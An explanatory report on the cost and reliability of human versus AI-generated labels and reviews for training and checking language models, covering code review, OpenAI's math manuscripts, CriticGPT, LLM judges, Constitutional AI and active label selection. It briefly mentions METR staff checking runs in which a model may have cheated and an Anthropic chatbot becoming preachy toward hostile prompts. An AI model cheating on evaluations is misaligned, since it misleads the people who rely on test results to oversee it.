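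When people did review AI-written changes, they still spent more time on them. After adjusting for size, these changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other changes that month. They may have been more complicated in ways that line count doesn't measure.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a disagreement among programmers. Some see human review as the bottleneck holding back AI's benefits, while others want people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has taken an extreme version of the first view, instructing its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." That may be reasonable for a tool with thorough tests and few users, but it is harder to defend for software that controls a hospital's drug pumps.

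### Who can check 722 mathematical manuscripts?

In mathematics, too, models can produce difficult work faster than people can check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while mathematicians typically need months or years to review a major result.

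If one mathematician took a month to check each family, checking all 372 would take 31 years. At 160 hours a month and Mercor's average pay, that would cost about $6.6 million. Many of the results will be easier to check, but some concern famous problems that few people can judge. A laboratory that collects labels in rounds can't wait months to learn which of two proofs was correct.

The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected two related ones, according to Retraction Watch, as cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is weak evidence of how many errors remain, since nobody could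 have read most of the collection in a day.

Press reports conflict on whether experts have confirmed OpenAI's results on major math problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. Engadget also writes that mathematicians still need to assess the results, which fits the International Business Times account better.

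### When checking is cheaper than doing

But checking work is often much easier than doing it. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. RLHF depends on a similar difference. This argument is strongest when someone can specify in advance what makes an answer correct, and a program or a quick look at a source can confirm it.

Once a programmer has written good tests, running them on another thousand programs costs almost nothing, but a program can pass the tests and still be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the dataset had an average of 34 per problem. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software scores it automatically, presumably because usable software also has to be readable and fit with the rest of a project.

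Automatic scoring also leaves some work for people. METR tests a new model with about 1,000 runs. These take about a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of technical failures and partly because several people check runs in which the model may have cheated. Building an automatic checker can also take skilled work, though AI may reduce it. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an AI system that designed its own checker reached about 70% of a human expert's quality in 5% of the time.

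**Formal proofs.** A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection have a version in Lean. A mathematician doesn't have to search the Lean versions for sign errors. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim and that its assumptions are reasonable, and decide whether the result is new or important.

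The cost of translating proofs into Lean is falling now that models can do it. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, OpenAI says that its model spent 88 hours on a solution and then 17 hours formalising and verifying it. The checking took 19% as long as the solving, and it used a computer's time instead of an expert's. This method doesn't work for a marketing plan or a medical consultation, because people can't state exactly what would make the answer correct.

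If a buyer could divide a twelve-hour task into twelve one-hour parts, ordinary annotators at $31 an hour could review them all for $37 instead of $133. The total reading time would be the same, so the saving would come entirely from lower pay. Some of the saving would go to paying an expert to check that the parts fit together.

Splitting the work into parts and checking each one separately works for a thousand separate mathematics problems or a long list of facts. METR excludes such work from its long tasks because each problem might take only an hour, however many there are. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault. A reviewer can't tell whether the fourth repair was right without knowing about the first three.

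An AI critic is a model that points out possible errors to a human judge. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one, CriticGPT, in 2024. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so they knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

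CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist, and each false report wastes a reviewer's time or, worse, leads them to reject good code. The best argument for keeping a person involved is that contractors who worked with the critic wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and included fewer invented bugs than the critic alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second annotator reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious. Without a critique, second annotators marked "flawless" answers down that severely only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had already flagged. Even so, a tool that identifies which answers need a second look could save a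 lot of expensive reading.

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, and newer studies have tried AI help on harder or messier material. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human review for 48.6% of papers, and at least as good as the worst for 73.4%. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than people did, but more of their points were incorrect. An editor who knows the field can discard the incorrect points, but an ordinary annotator may be unable to recognise them.

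The way an AI assistant presents its help affects how well people use it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested an assistant that helped people check facts in a model's answers. It made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. Using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine human and AI ratings gave better results than either people or AI achieved alone. This method would also let a buyer save human time for the doubtful cases.

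This kind of help suits fact-checking because the annotator can read the source and decide. Judging a long series of actions is harder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed AI agents' work through an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. For a buyer who pays by the hour, the faster reviews would lower the price of a label without making it more reliable.

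## Can AI-generated labels replace human ones?

AI can already do much of the labelling that developers used to buy from crowdworkers, for a small fraction of the price. When researchers trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same answers, people liked the two models' output about equally. But people still have to decide what counts as a better answer and check whether the AI applies that standard well.

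### How a model labels a pair

Developers call the model that gives the label a judge. It is often a general-purpose language model with no special training for the job. For the two goldfish poems, the procedure would go like this:

1. The developer writes a prompt containing a standard (for example, "choose the poem that is funnier and easier to read aloud"), the user's request and the two poems, numbered 1 and 2.
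2. The judge may write out its reasoning before it chooses.
3. The judge answers "1" or "2". The developer can also read off the probability it gave to each number, say 80% for the rhyming poem.
4. The developer swaps the poems and asks again. This time the judge gives the rhyming poem 60%, so the average is 70%.
5. The developer may repeat the question many times and pool the votes.
6. The result goes into training in place of a human label. A reward model can learn from the 70% directly, while DPO needs one chosen and one rejected answer.

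Swapping the order of the answers is necessary because many AI judges favour an answer for its position. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on pairs of summaries. The largest chose the same position before and after the swap for 18% of pairs, usually the first, and the smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging the two readings cancels this bias, but it can't produce a preference if the model judged only by position. If a judge gives 80% to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 50%, and the developer has paid for two readings without learning which is better.

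The benefit of pooling votes is less certain. In the same study, averaging 16 samples of the judge's reasoning lowered its agreement with people from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes on each pair, in random order, and kept the majority choice. On average, a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on chatbot answers and 88% on summaries, so using one vote instead of 32 would have changed only about one label in ten. Judging accounted for about 99% of the cost of their AI-made data. With a single vote, each pair would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. They didn't test whether the extra votes improved the trained models.

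### Constitutional AI and the first price comparison

The method began at Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without having people label any answers for harm. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

In the first stage of training, the model answered a harmful request, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised its answer according to a principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the less harmful of the two, using a principle drawn at random for each pair. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 AI labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness,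 so people still supplied about 43% of the preference data.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting chatbot as less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the comparison was slightly unfair to the second chatbot, because Anthropic had collected its harmlessness labels under older instructions that led annotators to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the objection.

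AI labels are also easier to replace when a developer changes its mind about what a good answer is and the old labels no longer fit. In the $5-a-pair example, relabelling 100,000 pairs by hand would cost $500,000 and take 11 weeks. An AI judge could do it for about $1,000 to $2,000 at the prices in Banerjee and colleagues' study. But a badly worded principle causes trouble just as quickly. With too much training, Anthropic's chatbot became preachy and told people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Anthropic's researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this.

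*Constitutional AI* didn't test human and AI labels on the same pairs. Lee and colleagues did so in 2023, and had people evaluate the trained models:

| Result, as judged by people | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

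The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. Part of the improvement over the starting model came from longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the 73% and 71% to 61% and 59%, but the two kinds of label remained about equal.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents, compared with 67 cents for a human one. The AI estimate covered two judgements at GPT-4's 2023 prices, or about 3 cents each. Banerjee and colleagues used a smaller model as the judge, and at 2026 prices it cost about 0.03 cents per judgement, roughly a ninetieth as much.

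The AI judge agreed with people on 78% of summaries, slightly above the 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. This comparison favors the judge, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the annotator had expressed a strong preference. People would presumably agree more often on those pairs too.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, in which the judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those from the usual method with the same small judge. One likely reason is that the judge always scored the current model's answers, so no labels went out of date. Human annotators would be too slow for this method, because training would have to wait for their scores.

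### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of AI and human labels, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy far more AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues tested what difference this makes. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts.

The human data came from existing public datasets, including NVIDIA's, with an assumed price of $1.30 per pair. For the synthetic data, one language model wrote the conversations and both answers, and another chose the better answer. Each synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries.

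| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Each model first learned to imitate the chosen answers and then trained on the preference pairs with DPO. For each of 2,048 test prompts, another AI judge compared the model's answer with a reference answer. The model's win rate was the share of these comparisons it won.

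Most of the helpfulness improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. The share of Olmo's answers that broke off mid-sentence also rose, from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on up to $1,000 of NVIDIA's human data barely improved. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

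On summaries, human data didn't match synthetic data for any of the three models. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with $300 of human data, and it took $13,000 of human data to reach 52%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples can be enough to damage a skill the model already has but too few to improve it.

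They also split $13,000 between the two kinds of data, spending 95–99% of it on human pairs. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources, and several were worse than either. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that 1% of the budget bought about 12,700 of them, while the other 99% bought about 9,900 human pairs. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones. Neither experiment reserved human labels for pairs that were difficult for the AI, which may be a better way to combine the two.

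Human data varied widely in quality. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses the scores of Reddit comments as a measure of people's preferences, though a joke can get more votes than a useful answer. Training on it made all three models worse.

### How far the result applies

The budgets were equal only up to $1,000. Nobody trained a model on $13,000 of synthetic data alone. For helpfulness, nobody tested human data between $1,000 and $13,000, so it might have caught up at $3,000 or only at $12,000.

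The $1.30 is an assumption, and correcting it would probably favour synthetic data. At $5.00 a pair, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $50,000. They would cost $400, about where synthetic data levelled off, only at 4 cents a pair, which is less than half the lowest price the Skywork team reported.

The larger problem is that the datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. Some of the human data was also old, with summaries from a 2020 project and one set of chatbot conversations from 2022. Because the models began by imitating the chosen answers, better-written answers would have helped them even if the AI's labels were no better than people's. So the experiment shows that a cheap synthetic dataset can outperform an expensive older one, but Lee and colleagues' results are better evidence about the labels themselves.

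An AI judge also scored the results, and its instructions may have influenced the scores. For summaries, the instructions prioritized conciseness over coverage. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. Length can't explain everything, since models trained on the mixtures wrote the shortest summaries and still lost to those trained on synthetic data. The judge agreed with each of the two researchers on 66–78% of the 50 comparisons they checked per task, but this figure is rough because the sample is so small.

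Banerjee and colleagues leave open what would happen with larger models. An eight-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic data, and about half of its output was too repetitive, too long or otherwise unusable. A stronger model might generate more varied conversations and raise the level at which the gains stop. But a large model in training might gain less, because it might already do most of what a small judge can teach it.

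The synthetic data also depended on earlier human work. The model that wrote it had already been trained on example answers and was given a conversation from Anthropic's human dataset as a guide to format, and its output was trimmed to match the lengths of human data. The price of one or two cents covers running the models but not creating them. That is the right price for a developer who can download the models for free, but it doesn't show what AI labels would cost if nobody had paid for human data first.

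### Cheap labels and confident mistakes

A lower price is less attractive if models trained on the labels make worse mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of hate speech on TikTok, compared both. The labels recorded whether a German comment was hostile to immigrants, which also calls for judgement. People labelled 5,000 comments for about $416, and GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. A cheaper model first selected the comments about immigration for another $6.14.

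The researchers used the labels to train four small classifiers and tested them against the majority view of human annotators. With 3,800 labels from each source, the results were about equal. Three of the four classifiers did better with all of GPT-5.2's training labels (about 24,800) than with the human ones. Their scores were 0.024 to 0.045 higher on a 0-to-1 scale that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The fourth scored 0.718 instead of 0.740.

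The study estimates that the 3,800 human training labels cost $316, about 11 times what GPT-5.2 cost. This overstates the difference, because it divides the $416 total evenly among the comments. One person judged each training comment, while three to six people judged each of the 1,200 test comments. Dividing each phase's pay by the number of judgements gives a cost of about $165 for the training labels. The other $250 went to the human test set, which was needed whether the training labels came from people or GPT-5.2.

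Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had about the same balance of false alarms and missed cases as those trained on human labels, but were more confident when wrong. They gave more than 90% confidence to 11–30% of their mistakes, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. With labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, the figure was 21–39%. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to a moderator would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

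The mistakes in the AI labels also depended on the topic. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and every other AI set-up made the same mistake, so more labels from any of these models would have repeated it. On other topics, the mistakes came from the wording of the question. When asked a single question about hostility, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition. When asked first whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration and then whether it was negative about immigrants, it flagged 34%, within a percentage point of the human rate. People had also agreed poorly when given a single question, so clearer instructions helped both kinds of annotator.

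### Whose preferences does a judge apply?

Human labels depend on whom the developer hires, while AI labels depend on who writes the standard and how the AI judge interprets it. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic say that they chose their 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a larger group of people should revise them before wider use. An outsider can read a short list of principles and object to it, which nobody can do with 100,000 separate labels.

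But the wording of a principle only partly determines the judge's labels. The judge still has to decide, for instance, whether a wise and polite person would mention God in a message of condolence, and its choice comes from training the developer may know little about. The secular leaning that Zhang and colleagues found in language models' own answers may carry over to their judgements, though the survey didn't test that.

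Asking the judge to predict what most people want creates a different problem, because it hides how many people disagree. Banerjee and colleagues' scoring prompt asked for "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". If 60% of people prefer the secular message, a judge that follows this instruction perfectly will choose it all 32 times, and the votes will look unanimous although 40% of people disagree. High agreement among an AI judge's votes shows only that the model is consistent, so a developer who wants to know how opinion is split still has to ask people.

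### When the judge and the trained model share a taste

A model trained on an AI judge's labels picks up the judge's biases along with its standards. If the judge favors numbered lists, the trained model will write more of them, and the same judge will then rate its answers higher. Lambert describes how AI feedback was first used to replace preference labels and later to evaluate finished models and grade answers against rubrics. A developer that uses one judge for all three jobs may never notice the bias.

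Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a closely related effect. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate "student" models on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The researchers calculated this excess for both students in each pair and averaged the two:

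| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large whenever Gemini was one of the judges and almost absent when it wasn't. The low scores in the last row don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were unbiased. The measure compares judges with each other and not with people, so two judges with the same bias would also score close to zero.

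The effect was stronger for smaller student models and grew with the share of AI-written text in the training data. It was also stronger on subjective questions, where developers most need a judge because no automatic check exists. These students learned from AI-written answers, not AI labels, so the size of the effect may differ for labels.

Using unrelated models for different jobs reduces the risk. Banerjee and colleagues used models from three different families to write the answers, label them and score the results. A second scoring model agreed with the first on 84% of comparisons for helpfulness but only 66% for summaries, so using a different scoring model could change some of the findings. Unrelated models can still make the same mistake, as the comments about border control showed.

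### What it costs to check the judge

The judge can be checked by having people label a sample of the same pairs and counting how often it agrees with them, but the human labels contain mistakes too. If annotators are right 75.5% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a perfect judge will agree with a single annotator on only 75.5% of pairs. A judge that is right 90% of the time will agree on about 70%, assuming its mistakes are independent of the annotator's. A small sample can't distinguish between these two judges.

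The difference is clearer against a majority vote of three annotators, which the perfect judge matches about 85% of the time and the other judge about 78%. Checking 385 pairs this way, enough for a margin of error of at most 5 points, costs about $1,900 at $5.00 a pair. Banerjee and colleagues spent less than that, $1,068, on their entire helpfulness dataset, which has 105,000 AI labels. Separate checks on ten topics, which might reveal a problem like the one with border control, would cost about $19,000.

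The developer also has to repeat the check after changing the judge, the prompt or the kind of answers it evaluates. Lee and colleagues advise treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law, where a model's biases could do serious harm. Using experts makes the check far more expensive. At $1,332 a pair, the price for the twelve-hour tasks in the earlier example, 385 pairs would cost about $513,000.

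## How far can fewer, better-chosen human labels go?

A developer that relies on AI labels still has to decide which pairs people should judge. Choosing them carefully cut the number of human labels by half in some experiments and by more than 90% in others. But the largest reductions come from tests in which a model supplied the labels instead of annotators, or in which the researchers had corrected the human labels beforehand. Real annotators are less consistent, so careful selection may help much less in practice.

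### What one label can teach

If a reward model gives one answer a 95% chance of being chosen, asking an annotator will usually just confirm the prediction. The expected information in the annotator's choice, measured in bits, is:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Here p is the reward model's prediction, and one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. If the model gives one response a 95% chance of being chosen, the label provides 0.29 bits on average. The expected choice provides 0.07 bits, and the surprising one provides 4.3 but occurs one time in twenty. A pair predicted at 55% provides 0.99 bits on average, about 3.5 times as much. If close pairs also take 3.5 times as long to judge, the developer learns no more per hour from them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a question's cost and simplicity among the factors that developers may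 need to consider when selecting questions.

However, a coin flip also gives a full bit of information, and we learn nothing useful from it. If 55% of people prefer the rhyming goldfish poem, a prediction of 55% is already correct, and another label won't improve it. The survey therefore separates uncertainty about what people want from randomness in their answers.

One way to tell them apart is to train several versions of the reward model and see whether they disagree. The useful part of the information is H for the average prediction minus the average H of the separate predictions. With two versions that the developer trusts equally, it works out like this:

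| Predictions | Average | Information in the choice | Part that helps decide which version is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 |
| 55% and 55% | 55% | 0.99 bits | 0 |
| 95% and 15% | 55% | 0.99 bits | 0.54 bits |

The method fails when all the versions share a mistake. If they all give 95% to an answer with an invented citation, the developer has no signal that anyone should check it.

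### Asking where the predictions disagree

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built this idea into a complete training method at Google DeepMind:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in every pair a person would choose.
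3. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the pair on which the hundred predictions vary most.
4. An annotator chooses between the two answers.
5. The algorithm updates the reward model and the language model, then moves on to the next 64 prompts.

In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The algorithm ranked the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative, and the pair "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative.

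A nine-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than 20,000 labels did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. At the example's $1.67 per label, the labels would cost about $33,000 instead of $333,000.

Better selection accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction in labels. In the ordinary method, all 200,000 choices were between answers from the untrained starting model, whereas developers usually collect labels in rounds. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that collected fresh answers every 25,600 choices and one that updated continuously but picked pairs at random. Both did much better than the ordinary method, so a developer that already works in rounds would see a smaller reduction.

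A reward model also took the place of human annotators. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it both made the choices and scored the final results. Its choices were partly random, but they followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and always reflected the same set of preferences. Annotators with different tastes and circular preferences would be harder to learn from.

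The paper's claim of a thousandfold saving in labels is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both to predict that a million well-chosen labels would match a billion ordinary ones. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the curve for the ordinary method extends to 5,000 times as many labels as were tested. A small error in its shape could greatly change the estimated saving.

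The algorithm also poses a practical problem because it needs each batch of 64 choices before it can select the next. Twenty thousand labels make about 313 batches, so collection would take six years if each batch had to wait for a weekly delivery like the ones Lambert described. A developer would need annotators working live or much larger batches, though larger batches might give up some of the saving.

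Earlier savings were smaller. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, matched ordinary DPO with about half as many preference labels, and Asghari and colleagues put the gains in previous work at two to five times. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) found that the best method used both the reward model's scores and an estimate of its uncertainty. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over other selection methods on existing preference datasets. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also produced better models than fixed rules for choosing pairs did, but the researchers left human annotation to future work and acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computing.

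*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection on simulated control tasks, using choices from many crowdworkers. None of the active methods beat its random counterpart. This suggests that savings measured with a consistent simulated annotator may disappear when many people supply the labels. It doesn't show that selection always fails with real people, because the paper's own method was designed for a single annotator and no method predicted the crowd's choices well.

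### Sending each pair to a person or a model

Instead of leaving the easy pairs unlabelled, a developer can give them to an AI judge and save the people for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used this procedure:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.
3. They trust the labels at the top of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly prefers the answer that GPT-4o rejected, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
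4. People label the pairs just above the bottom, where mistakes are common but harder to correct automatically.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

The reward model's scores can reveal a mistake in GPT-4o's labels when the mistake conflicts with a pattern in the other labels. If GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but once chose an inaccurate one, the reward model will probably score that summary poorly.

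In each round, people labelled 1% of the full dataset. After they had labelled 6% of a set of chatbot conversations or 7% of a set of summaries, the latest reward model relabelled everything, and the researchers trained a language model on the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared its answers with those of a model trained only on example answers:

| Labels used in training | Win rate, chatbot answers | Win rate, summaries |
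|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with people on a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| People on every pair, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Selecting the pairs clearly worked better than choosing them at random. For the chatbot data, people would label about 9,700 pairs instead of 161,000. At $1.67 per label, that would cost about $16,000 instead of $268,000. The saving shrinks if the selected pairs take longer to judge. At three times the usual time per pair, 6% of the labels would take 18% of the work.

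The "correction" in the table makes the 6–7% figure much less certain. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which changed 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. The experiment then used these corrected labels in place of new answers from people. Producing the 6–7% that the method used therefore required all the original human labels. The corrected labels are also unusually easy for a reward model to learn, because they already match a reward model's predictions.

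The researchers did this to remove mistakes made by tired or careless annotators, and training on the corrected labels gave better results. But a developer starting from nothing would get labels that still contained the mistakes. Asking three people about each selected pair would remove some of these mistakes, but it would also triple the number of labels needed, from 6% to 18%.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, used a second AI model to estimate how likely each AI label was to be wrong, and people reviewed the most suspect labels. This saved up to 90% of the human work, and on most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of those trained on human labels. A different model was usually better at finding errors than the one that had written the labels. The tasks included naming the object in a picture and recognising irony. The researchers treated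 the human labels as correct, which is more reasonable for identifying a car in a photograph than for judging a message of condolence.

Some uncertain pairs can go to an AI judge instead of a person. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sent pairs that a cheap reward model was unsure about to a more expensive AI judge. This worked significantly better than sending the judge randomly chosen pairs at the same cost. A developer could add people as a third step for pairs that are also difficult for the judge.

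HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues (2025), chooses a mixture of human and AI labels instead of routing pairs one at a time. It predicts how good a reward model each mixture would produce and picks the best mixture. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER's tests covered reward models and their use in picking the best of several answers, but didn't show whether language models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning would also benefit.

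### Using a small verified set to clean a large one

The Skywork team already had tens of millions of public preference pairs, many of them badly labelled. Liu and colleagues used people to find out which could be trusted:

1. People check a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. The researchers call these labels "gold".
2. The team trains a reward model on AI labels and tests it on the gold pairs.
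3. The algorithm looks for unchecked pairs similar to the ones that the reward model found difficult. It retrieves eight for each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, and fewer for those it got right. A correct prediction at 95% leads to one new pair, and a correct prediction at 55% leads to four.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.
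5. People check more pairs, and the team repeats the process. After eight rounds, it had about a million pairs.
6. Reward models then filter the remaining tens of millions automatically. Language models re-examine pairs whose existing label conflicts with the reward model's prediction, and a separate reward model trained only on gold labels provides another check.

The final training set contained 26 million pairs, of which people had fully checked under 2%.

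In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million pairs without this process failed to improve on the small starting set. With the process, results kept improving as the dataset grew. Training on about 290,000 of the curated pairs was enough for an eight-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier public one, which had 70 billion. But producing those pairs required the human checks, so a developer who bought 290,000 labels might not get the same result.

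An experiment on the first round helps explain the improvement. Language models filtering the data without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing language models similar gold examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points, with almost no extra human work. The team couldn't afford to repeat the comparison for all eight rounds.

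The language models also agreed more often with the gold labels when they had human guidance. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, the models alone agreed 75% of the time, compared with 93% when they had guidance and similar examples. People working without AI tools agreed 81% of the time. This comparison favours the combined method, since the gold labels came from people who could use AI tools.

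Adding the pairs that the process had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Liu and colleagues warn that they didn't check these reversed labels thoroughly, and that some may reflect only what current benchmarks reward.

The project's suggested budget for a developer with $50,000 puts half into 50,000 human-checked pairs at 50 cents each and half into cheaper automatic stages. The budget doesn't quite add up, because 500,000 AI labels at 5 cents each use the whole second half and leave nothing for the several million pairs to be filtered at a cent each. If human checking cost $5 a pair, the first half would buy only 5,000 pairs, and the project didn't test whether so few would be enough.

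### Demonstrations or comparisons?

A developer with a fixed budget also has to split it between demonstrations, which the model imitates, and comparisons of the model's answers. With too few demonstrations, the model may write such poor answers that comparing them teaches it little, but buying too many leaves less money to show it which of its own answers are better.

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tested five ways to split up to 15,000 examples between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, ranging from no demonstrations to only demonstrations. They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and giving helpful answers. Most experiments used demonstrations followed by DPO, while others replaced the preference pairs with verifiable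 rewards.

On most tasks, 55–75% of the whole range of splits scored within 10% of the best one. If the best split scored 80, for example, these would score at least 72. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one from the same family. The researchers therefore recommend trying several splits on a small model and using one from the acceptable range for the large model.

A 10% loss is not trivial, though, when human checking added 2.3 points in total in Skywork's first round. The acceptable range was narrower at stricter tolerances. It grew with model size partly because larger models had higher best scores, so a 10% tolerance allowed a larger absolute drop.

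The recommended trial saves computing but not necessarily human labels. To test all five splits with 5,000 examples, a developer needs 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, twice as many examples as the final training run will use. Smaller trials gave noisy results. By Wang and colleagues' figures, computing costs at most 0.03 cents per example, compared with 50 cents to a dollar for human annotation. The advice is most useful to a developer who can run the trial on a public dataset for a similar task.

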